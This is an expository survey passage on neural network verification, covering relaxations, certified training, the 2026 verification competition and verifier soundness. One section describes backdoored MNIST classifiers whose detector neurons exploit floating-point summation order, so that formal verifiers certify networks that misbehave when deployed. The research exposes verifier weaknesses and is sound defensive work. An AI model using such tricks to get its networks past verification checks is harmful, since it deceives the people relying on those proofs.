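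Finding useful inequalities for every group of neurons in a large network takes a long time, so *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) does it only for a small selection. The paper selects neurons using the rules that verifiers normally use to decide where to split, since those rules already identify the neurons whose triangle relaxations lose the most precision. With this method added, the verifier Marabou solved 49% more queries on MNIST networks, with 17% less running time.

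Semidefinite programming extends linear programming and can also represent interactions between neurons. Its bounds are typically the tightest, but they are very slow to compute. Wang and colleagues proved more images robust than semidefinite programming did, in about a thousandth of the time, by running branch and bound with bounds that are quick to compute and stopping it early. So a tighter relaxation is not always the best use of a fixed amount of computing time.

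### How precise a relaxation can be

Many networks compute the same function, so we might avoid loose bounds by choosing one that suits the relaxation. Several theorems show to what extent this is possible.

Interval arithmetic is limited as a way to prove robustness. In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) considered points at 2, 4, 6, ... along a line, with alternating labels. A network with one hidden layer can classify any number of these points correctly and robustly, but with nine or more points, intervals cannot prove that any such network is robust at a radius of 0.5 around every point. For networks of any depth, three points are enough to guarantee that intervals cannot prove some true robustness property. This is a limit on exactness, because earlier work had shown that any continuous function has a network whose interval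 bounds are as close to the true bounds as we like.

The triangle relaxation does better for functions of a single input. According to Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, every convex piecewise linear function of one input has a network that triangles bound exactly. With two inputs, they fail on something as simple as the larger of two numbers. We can write this function as

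max(x1, x2) = x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2)

The network x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2) computes the maximum of x1 and x2, so its largest possible value is 1 when both inputs lie between 0 and 1. The triangle relaxation gives ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + ½, which makes the upper bound on the network's output (x1 + x2)/2 + ½, and this reaches 1.5. Baader and colleagues proved that every other ReLU network for this function also has a loose bound on at least one box of inputs.

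Relaxing neurons jointly solves this example, but it doesn't give exact bounds for every network. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, give a small counterexample. The inputs again lie between −1 and 1, and the first layer computes

u1 = ReLU(−x1 − 1.5x2 − 0.5) and u2 = ReLU(−x1 + 1.5x2 − 0.5)

The remaining layers compute |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|. At the input (−1, −1) the first layer outputs (2, 0), and at (−1, 1) it outputs (0, 2). Any convex set that contains both points also contains their midpoint, (1, 1), where the final value is 0. The first layer never outputs (1, 1), because u1 + u2 is at most 1 whenever both neurons are on, and the network's true minimum is 1. So a verifier that relaxes one layer at a time gets a lower bound of 0 or less, even with the best possible convex relaxation of the first layer.

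Relaxing more layers together does not solve the problem for deeper networks. Mao and colleagues prove that a relaxation covering any fixed fraction of the layers, even 99%, fails on some networks. They construct these networks by inserting layers that pass their values on unchanged, until the two halves of the network are too far apart for any joint constraint to connect them. They also prove that the error can be arbitrarily large, even relative to the true values, so it is not just a result of scaling up the output weights. Only a relaxation of the entire network at once is always exact, and computing that is as hard as the original query.

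These results concern worst cases, and splitting overcomes all of them. Mao and colleagues compared branch and bound using triangle relaxations with branch and bound using the best layer-by-layer relaxation of all the neurons together. In the worst case over splitting orders, the second method never needs more subproblems than the first, and on some networks it needs exponentially fewer than branch and bound with CROWN-style bounds. But it takes much longer to bound each subproblem, so the proof may not be faster.

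## Training networks to be verifiable

Many networks can do the same task, and some are much easier to verify than others. Certified training aims to produce an easily verified network by minimising a proved upper bound on the worst-case loss.

### Robust networks that resist proof

Adversarial training makes a network harder to attack but not necessarily easier to verify. For one PGD-trained MNIST network, the exact solver that Salman and colleagues used left an 18-point gap between the lower and upper bounds on the share of images that can fail.

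Each undecided neuron makes verification harder because it loosens the bounds on the next layer, which leaves more neurons undecided there. Branch and bound then has more neurons to split and starts from a looser bound. Training against PGD lowers the loss at the inputs PGD finds, but it doesn't directly reward tight bounds.

The gap between accuracy under attack and proved accuracy can be very large. In *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023) cite an ImageNet network with 57.70% accuracy under attack at a radius of 4/255. The best proved accuracy they could cite was 9.54%, on shrunken images at a radius of only 1/255.

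One remedy is to penalise undecided neurons during training so that a mixed-integer solver has fewer binary variables to branch on. Xiao and colleagues used this penalty and proved an error rate of at most 4.40% on MNIST at ε = 0.1. But the penalty gives no meaningful measure during training of how many images the solver will prove safe, as Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) point out in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*.

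### Turning a bound into a training loss

Any method that computes a lower bound on the margin can provide such a measure. The loss falls as the margin rises, so the loss at the lower bound is at least as high as the true worst-case loss. With two classes, for example, the cross-entropy loss at margin m is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ). In the two-neuron example with c = 2.5, the true smallest margin is 0.5 and the triangle bound is −0.5. The worst-case loss is therefore 0.47, and the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 0.97. An attack gives a lower bound instead:

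adversarial loss ≤ worst-case loss ≤ verified loss

Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope*, trained networks on a verified loss of this kind. They replaced each undecided ReLU with its triangle, which gives a convex set containing every output that the allowed changes can produce. Solving a linear program for every training image at every step would take far too long. But any allowed choice of dual multipliers gives a valid bound, so they used a formula to compute a good choice instead of searching for the best one. Gradient descent can then change the weights to lower the bound.

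On most of the tasks tested, the bound could not rule out failure on a single test image for an ordinarily trained network. After certified training, the error rate on MNIST at ε = 0.1 was provably at most 5.82%. The same bound can be used to screen new, unlabelled images. If the network's answer provably stays the same throughout the box of radius ε around an image, that image can't be an altered copy, within that radius, of one that the network would label differently. Flagging all other images catches every adversarial example within the radius, along with some harmless images.

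### Interval bound propagation

Gowal and colleagues used a much looser bound, interval arithmetic, which is called interval bound propagation (IBP) in this setting. If the intervals for a layer's inputs have centres μ and radii r, the intervals for its weighted sums have centres Wμ + b and radii |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. Computing the bounds takes about as much computation as running the network twice. On a small MNIST network, each pass through the training data took them 3.5 seconds, compared with 1.5 seconds for ordinary training, 8.5 seconds for training against PGD and two minutes for a later version of Wong and Kolter's method.

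Interval bounds are usually far too loose for an ordinary network, but training can change the network to make them tight. Suppose the two neurons in our example have input weights (1, a) and (1, −a), with a between 0 and 1. The smallest margin on the square is c − 2 for every such a. But each neuron can output up to 1 + a, so the interval bound is c − 2 − 2a. Training on this bound pushes a towards zero, where the bound is exact. At a = 0, however, the margin is c − 2ReLU(x1), which does not depend on x2. If fitting the data requires x2, the ordinary loss pushes a back up.

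The full training loss therefore combines the two:

κ · ordinary loss + (1 − κ) · interval loss

Gowal and colleagues start with κ = 1 and reduce it to ½ while slowly raising ε from zero to its target. Training was unstable without the gradual increase in ε. The table shows how well their trained networks fit the bounds. It gives the share of test images that intervals alone could not prove safe, and the share that a mixed-integer solver could not prove safe with ten minutes per image.

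| Data set | ε | Intervals alone | Mixed-integer solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 2.92% | 2.23% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 8.21% | 8.05% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 55.88% | 49.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 68.44% | 67.96% |

The best earlier result on MNIST at ε = 0.3 was 19.32%. Wong and Kolter's approach still did better only on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where the intervals remained loosest.

### Mixing attacks with intervals

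The interval loss can be far above the true worst-case loss, so minimising it restricts the network more than robustness requires. De Palma and colleagues mix it with the adversarial loss, in a method called MTL-IBP:

(1 − α) · adversarial loss + α · interval loss

Setting α = 0 gives adversarial training and α = 1 gives pure interval training. Between these values, the mixture of the two losses may fall below the worst-case loss, so it is no longer a guaranteed upper bound. This doesn't affect the final proofs, because a branch-and-bound verifier checks the trained network separately.

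On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, MTL-IBP reached 80.11% standard accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images) and 63.24% certified accuracy. The best figures for pure interval training were 68.06% and 56.18%. The best α was between 0.001 and 0.01 at this radius, but about 0.5 at 8/255, where branch and bound is less effective and the network has to be easier to verify.

De Palma and colleagues found that the α that brought the mixture closest to the worst-case loss did not produce the best networks. They used branch and bound to estimate the worst-case loss on held-out images. The best networks came from training losses that overestimated it at 2/255 and underestimated it at 8/255.

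### The paradox of certified training

Replacing intervals with a tighter relaxation also seems natural. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) compared five relaxations on MNIST at ε = 0.3, using each one for both training and the final proofs. They measured tightness on one ordinarily trained network, by how many images they could prove safe with each relaxation across a range of radii.

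| Relaxation | Tightness | Certified accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals (IBP) | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN with interval bounds on hidden layers | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ, equivalent to Wong and Kolter's | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

Across six combinations of data set and network, intervals came first in five and a close second in the other.

These results conflict with what perfect optimisation would achieve. The relaxation hBox, which uses intervals only for undecided neurons, is strictly tighter than IBP, so it certifies every image that IBP certifies. With the best weights for IBP, hBox would score at least as well as IBP, and with its own best weights it would do no worse. Yet training with hBox gave a certified accuracy of 83.7%, compared with 86.8% for IBP, and on a fully connected network it gave 57.0%, compared with 74.0%. Differences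 in generalisation could also contribute, because the argument concerns the highest possible certified accuracy, whereas training minimises a loss on the training images. But Jovanović and colleagues identify two properties of the training loss that make good weights harder to find.

The first problem is that the bound can be discontinuous in the weights. Suppose a network outputs ReLU(x + w) + 1, where w is the only weight and x lies between −1 and 1. For every w between −1 and 1, the smallest output is 1, and interval bounds give exactly this value. CROWN instead bounds the ReLU from below with a line, using either 0 or x + w, whichever leaves less area between the line and the ReLU. It uses 0 when w is zero or negative, which gives a bound of 1, and x + w when w is positive, which gives a bound of w. Increasing w from 0 to 0.01 therefore lowers the bound from 1 to 0.01, even though the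 bound is flat just below zero. Larger networks have many such jumps, and gradient descent can step across one into a region from which it doesn't recover.

The other property is sensitivity to the weights. If we shift the first-layer weights by δ along the gradient, interval bounds are piecewise linear in δ. In DeepZ and CROWN, by contrast, the upper line has slope u/(u − l), where both u and l depend on the weights, so each layer builds ratios out of the previous layer's ratios. With two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the resulting polynomials can have degree up to 60,000, though this is not a typical value. Such functions can have many local optima where training gets stuck.

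An experiment with loosened intervals tested the effects of tightness and continuity separately. One version widened every interval by a fixed amount before each ReLU. Other versions widened it by only part of that amount, depending on where the interval's ends lay, which made the bounds tighter but introduced discontinuities. At one setting, the continuous version reached 73.4% certified accuracy. A tighter version with few discontinuities reached 78.3%, while one with 300 times as many averaged 24.9%. Tighter bounds therefore improved accuracy when there were few discontinuities, but enough discontinuities outweighed the benefit.

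Weight-space non-convexity directly affects verification. A relaxation is convex in the network's inputs and activations, but the loss it produces need not be convex, or even continuous, in the weights.

### Smoothing the loss

If the shape of the loss is the problem, smoothing it should improve training with tighter relaxations. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024) replaces the loss at each weight setting with its average over small Gaussian changes to the weights. In the one-weight example at w = 0, about half of the changed weights give a bound of 1 and the rest give one near 0. The average is about 0.5 and changes gradually with w.

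This average was approximated in two ways. One uses only loss values at randomly changed weights, while the other also uses gradients and is up to 40 times faster. The table shows the certified accuracies from one comparison. DeepPoly is mathematically the same relaxation as CROWN.

| Relaxation | No smoothing | Smoothing, loss values only | Smoothing with gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals (IBP) | 91.23% | 87.02% | 90.46% |
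| CROWN-IBP | 88.76% | 90.23% | 90.71% |
| DeepPoly | 90.04% | 91.53% | 91.88% |

With smoothing, intervals fall from first place to last and the tightest relaxation does best. This is good evidence for the explanation that Jovanović and colleagues proposed, because smoothing changes the training loss but not how tight each relaxation is. The practical gain is small, however, with the best smoothed result only 0.65 points above unsmoothed intervals. In tests by Balauca and colleagues, too little smoothing left a bad local minimum in place, and too much flattened the loss almost completely.

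Intervals therefore remain standard. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes them as the core of all recent state-of-the-art methods.

### Certified accuracies in 2026

Ladner and colleagues report results for six networks that Konstantin Kaulen trained with MTL-IBP. For each network, the verifier α,β-CROWN had a limit of 1,000 seconds per image on 10,000 test images.

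| Data set and ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 7 layers | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 7 layers, wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 7 layers | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 7 layers, wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 7 layers | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
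| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 7 layers, wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994 timed out. At 2/255, these timeouts make it impossible to tell which CIFAR-10 network is more robust. The smaller network is robust on 66.04% to 72.62% of the images, and the wide one on 60.28% to 74.61%. The wide network's lower certified accuracy may only mean it is harder to verify.

Allowing more time for verification may not help much. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) cut the verification time limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 seconds to 100 and still identified the same networks as having the best trade-offs. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, total verification time fell from 1,311 hours to 208. They recommend training networks that can be verified with little computation, instead of using longer time limits to prove a few more images safe.

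Kaulen and colleagues found that many published results are too optimistic, because researchers commonly choose training settings by how well those settings score on the test images. When the team chose settings on separate images instead, every method's results got worse.

### How much accuracy certified training has to cost

An ordinary CIFAR-10 network classifies about 95% of unaltered images correctly, while the 7-layer network certified at 8/255 classifies only 57.19% correctly. Any robust network can be expected to lose some accuracy, because it cannot rely on patterns that small changes reverse. But robustness alone doesn't explain a loss this large, since the top network on RobustBench has 93.68% standard accuracy and withstands attacks at the same radius on 73.71% of the images. That network had far more training data and computing power, so the two are not directly comparable.

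Gowal and colleagues provide a closer comparison on downscaled ImageNet images, with ε = 1/255. The error rate on unaltered images was 48.84% with ordinary training, 51.52% with training against PGD, and 84.04% with interval training. Under PGD attack, the error rate was 90.88% for the interval-trained network and 70.03% for the network trained against PGD. Most of the lost accuracy therefore came from making the network provable with intervals, which did not make it more resistant to attack.

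Better methods have since recovered some of this accuracy. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a 2021 version of interval training had 48.94% standard and 34.97% certified accuracy. The smaller 2026 network improves on this by more than eight points of standard accuracy but only about half a point of certified accuracy. Some of the progress comes from tuning. Kaulen and colleagues raised the standard accuracy of CROWN-IBP, a method from 2020, by nearly six points at 2/255 just by choosing better settings. They also found that certified accuracy at larger radii has stalled.

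Certified accuracy also depends on architecture. SortNet, whose structure limits how far a change to the input can move the output, had already reached 40.39% certified accuracy at 8/255, with 54.84% standard accuracy. The images therefore do not limit certified accuracy to the plateau near 35%. However, SortNet does worse than MTL-IBP on both measures at 2/255, so it is not a general solution.

Networks with nearly exact interval bounds can approximate any continuous function, so Jovanović and colleagues conclude that certified training is still far from its theoretical limit. But the approximation theorem only guarantees that suitable weights exist. The network may have to be very large, and gradient descent may not find suitable weights.

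## What current verifiers can prove and how reliable they are

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers on shared problems every year since 2020. Its results broadly show what these tools can do, but they also include wrong answers. Other research shows that even a correct proof about a network may not hold when the network runs on an actual computer.

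### The 2026 competition

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists seven tools and 16 regular benchmarks. The competition had grown by 2026, for which Ladner and colleagues list 13 tools and 24 regular benchmarks.

Each instance is a verification query with a time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related instances. The time limits in a benchmark were supposed to add up to at most six hours, but two benchmarks exceeded this. The organisers ran all the tools on rented machines of equal cost. A correct answer earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 150, and a timeout earned nothing, so guessing raised a tool's expected score only if the guess was right more than 93.75% of the time. The organisers then scaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark got 100.

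For most instances, nobody knows the correct answer in advance. When two tools give different answers, the one that reports a violation must supply a counterexample, and the organisers check it by running the network on it.

The regular track consists of the benchmarks that at least half of the participants voted for. In 2026 it had 467 networks and 3,373 instances. The table shows the top four tools and SuperSimple, the deliberately minimal one.

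| Tool | Properties proved | Violations found | Share of instances settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 93.8% |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 92.1% |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 79.4% |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 78.2% |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 46.0% |

α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 instances and Vibecheck 3,108. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak, who is also one of the organisers, created Vibecheck in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. It combines mostly known techniques, including bound propagation, mixed-integer solving and branch and bound, and it received no penalties in the regular track.

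### Why these rates do not carry over to other networks

One benchmark, safeNLP, supplies 1,080 of the 3,373 instances, and both leading tools settled all 1,080. Without safeNLP, the share of instances settled falls to 90.9% for α,β-CROWN and 31.7% for SuperSimple.

The people who propose benchmarks also decide how hard they are. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24, one of them with outside collaborators. It made two image benchmarks harder by removing the queries that plain CROWN could already prove. Konstantin Kaulen took 60 queries from the six certified-training networks described in the previous section, including 18 on which α,β-CROWN had already timed out. In the competition, α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60, or 63%. It had settled 95% of the full set Kaulen chose them from, with a longer time limit.

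Some proposers also simplified the networks. The object-detection benchmark uses a version of YOLOv2 with a much smaller network at its core. A high score on a benchmark may therefore be weak evidence of how a verifier would perform on the full-sized system the benchmark is named after.

### What makes a network hard to verify

The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties in a benchmark that uses VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights and 150,528 inputs. It proved only 123 of 200 properties in a benchmark that uses two vision transformers, which have about 70,000 weights each and take CIFAR-10 images with 3,072 inputs.

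Several differences favour VGG-16. Verifiers had an average of 20 minutes for each VGG-16 instance, compared with 100 seconds for each transformer instance. Some of the VGG-16 properties allow only a single pixel to change, while the transform
properties allow every input to change by 1/255. The transformer benchmark also leaves out queries that simple methods can prove.

Transformers also multiply activations by one another and apply exponentials, which are both harder to bound than ReLU. Splitting a ReLU once removes its relaxation error, but splitting the range of a product or an exponential only reduces the error, so the verifier may have to split the same operation many times.

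The number of inputs determines whether a verifier can divide the input region itself. Halving the range of each input once gives four pieces with two inputs, but 2³⁰⁷² pieces for a CIFAR-10 image. One benchmark has networks with up to 67 million weights, many of them zero, but only two inputs, and five tools settled all 32 of its instances.

Even a tiny network can be hard to verify over a large input region. One benchmark tests the stability of a drone controller, using a network with six inputs and a listed 275 weights. The benchmark's properties cover wide rings of possible flight states, and only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of the 68 true ones. α,β-CROWN settled 99 of 100 instances for image classifiers with up to 7.4 million weights, but there the region covered camera movements of only about a hundredth of a millimetre.

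Undecided neurons add to the difficulty even when the network's function stays the same. Relusplitter, a program by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, rewrites a network so that it computes the same outputs with more undecided neurons. The two-neuron example shows how this can work. Near the input (0.5, 0), the weighted sum z = x1 + x2 lies between 0.3 and 0.7, so the first neuron is always on and outputs z. We can replace it with two neurons:

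z = 0.5 + ReLU(z − 0.5) − ReLU(0.5 − z)

Both new neurons are undecided, so at z = 0.5 the triangle relaxation now allows any output between 0.4 and 0.6, although the true output is still 0.5. On the Relusplitter benchmark, which mixes original and rewritten networks, the two leading tools settled all 120 instances, while PyRAT settled 94.

Weights do matter when memory runs out. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) point out that standard bound propagation keeps all the weights and relaxation coefficients on one graphics processor. They adapt two methods used to train large models to split them across several processors.

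### Language models

None of the regular benchmarks includes a model that generates text. safeNLP comes closest, but the network it tests is a small classifier. Sentences are first converted into lists of 30 numbers using the language model Sentence-BERT. The classifier, which has 128 hidden neurons, then sorts these lists into two classes, for instance by whether a user is asking if the chatbot is human.

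For each sentence in the positive class, the designers generated variants with changed letters, changed words and new phrasings, then took the smallest box containing the number lists of all the variants. The property to verify is that the small network classifies every point in this box as positive. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved it for 418 boxes and found violations in the other 662.

A proof guarantees the classifier's answer for every variant the designers generated. It does not cover every rewording, because Sentence-BERT might place a new one outside the box. A violation is also hard to interpret, since the point where it occurs may not correspond to any sentence.

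Other researchers have verified whole transformers, typically proving that a text classifier gives the same answer after word substitutions or similar edits. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (Chen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework for formal fairness certificates and gives synonym substitution as an example of a change that can alter a prediction. Ladner and colleagues also cite *ZonoGPT*, a 2026 paper from the NeuralSAT team that works towards an abstract domain for large GPT models. An abstract domain is a way to represent all the values that a model's activations might take.

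Even with better bounds, someone would still have to choose which region of inputs to verify. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens, and a proof that covers synonyms of one prompt does not cover the rest. Someone also has to express the desired behaviour as a condition on the model's outputs, which is much harder for open-ended text than for a label.

### Wrong answers

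A sound verification method can have a buggy implementation. Eight of the 13 tools received at least one penalty in the 2026 regular track. Agate received 955 penalties, NeuralSAT 94, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14, ACT 10, SobolBox two, and CORA and α,β-CROWN one each.

The count includes reported violations that lacked a valid counterexample, so not all of these are false proofs. For example, Agate's developer traced invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug. SobolBox can report a property as proved after sampling inputs and searching for the extreme outputs, a method its developer calls unsound. The penalties were large enough to change the rankings. NeuralSAT solved 963 of the 1,080 safeNLP instances correctly, but 86 penalties left it with −3,270 points.

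A tool with no penalties may still have given false proofs, because the organisers usually detect a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. On the vision transformers, ACT reported all 200 properties as proved, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. The benchmark's designers had removed most images with known adversarial examples, and no tool found a new one, so ACT got full marks, as would any program that reported every property as proved without checking it.

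SoundnessBench addresses this problem with artificial queries, some of which have counterexamples that PGD is unlikely to find. α,β-CROWN found valid counterexamples in 45 of the 60 instances and Vibecheck in 39. SuperSimple, which relies on PGD to find violations, found none. NeuralSAT received eight penalties on this benchmark. α,β-CROWN, whose team proposed the benchmark, received its only penalty there.

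Rounding can also make it unclear which answer is right. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the stated conditions by less than a small tolerance. Suppose the two-neuron example has c = 2.00005. Its smallest margin is 0.00005, so the network never fails. But with a tolerance of 0.0001, the input (1, 0) would count as a failure, and two tools with opposite answers could both be correct.

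Since 2026, a counterexample's input has had to lie exactly within the stated region. The organisers compute the output with a fixed version of standard software. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is valid and refutes any reported proof. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still gets full points, but other tools are not penalised. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this rule is a compromise, because the organisers' software also rounds.

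### The network that runs is not the network in the proof

Verifiers usually prove properties of a network that computes with exact real numbers. Deployed networks use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, so they round after each operation and the result can depend on the order of operations. For example, in 64-bit arithmetic 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³, so (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ gives 0, while (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 gives 1. Graphics processors split long sums among many parallel units, so the order can vary between machines and sometimes between runs.

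Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds contain the exact output, and practically sound if they contain every output that the deployed network can produce. They prove that theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness. Interval arithmetic is practically sound if it uses exactly the same order of operations and precision as a deterministic deployment. If the order is unknown or varies, interval arithmetic can miss possible outputs.

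To test real verifiers, they hid backdoors in an MNIST classifier with 98.11% accuracy. Each backdoor contains a detector neuron that computes a fixed sum. If the sum comes out differently from the way it does in normal use, the backdoor changes the network's answers and accuracy drops to 0.11%. The hardest detector adds

1 + 1 + … + 1 + ω − ω

with 512 ones, where ω is 2⁵³ in 64-bit arithmetic. From left to right the sum is 512. If ω comes first, each 1 disappears in rounding and the sum is 0, which triggers the backdoor. A verifier that adds from left to right never rounds at all, so even careful bounds on its rounding error contain only 512.

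Szász and colleagues ran the three networks that detect the order of addition, using eight environments with different software, processors and batch sizes. They also tested eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on these networks and on others that detect numerical precision. A configuration passed only if it certified none of 100 test images.

| What triggers the backdoor | Environments that triggered it | Verifier configurations that missed it |
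|---|---|---|
| A different numerical precision | Tested separately | 10 of 10 |
| Many alternative orders | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Alternative orders that are harder for verifiers to cover | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Very few alternative orders | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

The precision backdoors worked as designed when the network ran at the other precision. Batch size alone could also change accuracy. With one software library on a graphics processor, the first order-sensitive network had 0.11% accuracy on single images and 98.11% on batches of ten.

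The last row is the weakest evidence of practical danger because none of the eight environments triggered that backdoor. All these networks also require an attacker who controls the weights. They show that someone who receives a network from an untrusted source cannot rely on a standard proof, but not how often rounding invalidates proofs about ordinary networks.

### A formally verified certifier

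One way to remove bugs from a verifier is to prove the verifier itself correct. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) does this for a method simple enough to make the proof practical. The method uses a Lipschitz constant L, an upper limit on how fast the margin can change as the input moves. If the margin at an input is greater than L·ε, every input within Euclidean distance ε gets the same answer.

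In the two-neuron example, the first layer and the output layer can each stretch a distance by at most √2, so L = √2 × √2 = 2. With c = 1.5, the margin at (0, 0) is 1.5, so there is no failure closer than 1.5/2 = 0.75. This bound is exact here, because the margin is zero at (0.75, 0). In larger networks, multiplying the layers' limits usually gives a value of L that is too high, so the method fails to certify many robust inputs.

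Tobler and colleagues found serious bugs in an earlier, unverified program for this method. They repeatedly halved the weights of one layer in an ordinary MNIST network and doubled those of the next, which leaves the network's function unchanged. The program then computed an L that was far too small and reported that 98.42% of test images were both correctly classified and robust at ε = 1.58. Attacks at that radius succeeded on 8,682 of the images it had certified. Another bug made the program certify any output whose scores were all equal, although the slightest change could break the tie.

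Their replacement is written in Dafny, a language whose tools check that code meets its specification. The replacement calculates with exact fractions, so its arithmetic never rounds, but its guarantee assumes that the network computes exactly too.

### Including rounding in the bound

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested how much that assumption matters. For three networks using 32-bit arithmetic with ordinary rounding, Murray found inputs that the verified program certified wrongly, but only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the radii people normally use, Murray searched for altered images that would disprove the certificates of real test images and found none.

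The result changed when Murray altered the weights of the MNIST network to add a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and cancel it in the output layer. This makes almost no difference in exact arithmetic, but it causes large rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the program still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images at ε = 0.3. At least 24 of these certificates were false. Similar changes produced at least 204 false certificates for a network that classifies clothing and 370 for one trained on CIFAR-10.

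Murray's remedy keeps the exact-arithmetic L and adds a separate bound on the rounding error that must hold for every input within the radius. The margin must exceed L·ε by enough to cover this error. The new check rejected every certificate that the searches had refuted and took milliseconds per image. It certified nearly as many images as before on every network except the CIFAR-10 one, where the drop was larger. Measuring that network's rounding errors before deployment recovered most of the loss.

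Murray developed the theory with help from generative AI and checked it with the proof assistant Rocq, so readers can concentrate on whether the definitions and assumptions are right. The Python program that applies the theory has no machine-checked proof of correctness. The method also covers only certain activation functions and assumes standard rounding.

Provable robustness is possible in principle despite rounding. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) show in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* that for any robust floating-point classifier, there is a floating-point network that gives identical answers and can be proved robust with interval arithmetic. As with the similar theorem for exact arithmetic, training may not find that network.

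### Proofs that another program can check

Users can check a counterexample, but they usually have to trust a verifier when it reports that a property is proved. Some researchers have therefore built verifiers that also write out their proofs so that a smaller program can check them.

For a ReLU network, such a proof can list the cases from branch and bound and show that each leads to a contradiction. In the two-neuron example with c = 2.5, a counterexample with both neurons on would have to satisfy 2.5 − 2x1 ≤ 0. Adding twice the constraint x1 ≤ 1 gives 2.5 ≤ 2, which is false. The proof only has to record the case and the multiplier 2. The checker can confirm the sum with exact fractions, regardless of how the verifier found the multiplier.

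The checker still has to confirm that the cases cover the whole region, and difficult queries can produce very long proofs. A proof about exact arithmetic also needs a separate bound on rounding error before it applies to the deployed network. Ladner and colleagues name compulsory proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition. Such a rule would have required ACT to give a proof that the organisers could check for each of its 200 answers on the vision transformers.

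## Stating the property to be verified

A proof establishes only the property that somebody wrote down, even if another program has checked the proof. To rule out failure, a verifier needs a formal statement of which inputs matter and which outputs would be wrong for them. Engineers could write one for ACAS Xu because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds, so "the other aircraft is directly ahead" can be written as a few inequalities. The inputs to a pedestrian detector are pixels, and nobody can write inequalities that pick out all the images of a pedestrian.

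Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016) write in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* that the main difficulty with image classification is that a classifier should match human perception, for which we have labelled examples but no formula. Mangal, Nori and Orso, in *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling*, observe that people use neural networks exactly when they have no logical specification. A formula that decided whether an image shows a pedestrian would itself be a pedestrian detector, so nobody would need to train one. Researchers therefore verify partial properties, which a good network should have but which even together do not guarantee correctness.

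### Local robustness as a substitute

The most common partial property is local robustness, which requires the network to give the same answer throughout a small region around a known input. Huang and colleagues assume that people could not tell the images in this region apart, so all have the same true class. The user chooses the region and the kinds of change that should not matter, such as scratches or a different camera angle. A verifier cannot check whether the user chose well, because that would require the missing formula.

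Local robustness covers very few inputs. At ε = 0.1, the box around an MNIST image spans at most a fifth of each pixel's range, so it fills at most 0.2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁻⁵⁴⁸, of the space of possible images. Most of that space is meaningless noise, so the figure exaggerates the problem, but a newly written 7 will almost certainly differ from every 7 in the test set by more than 0.1 in some pixel and so fall outside all their boxes.

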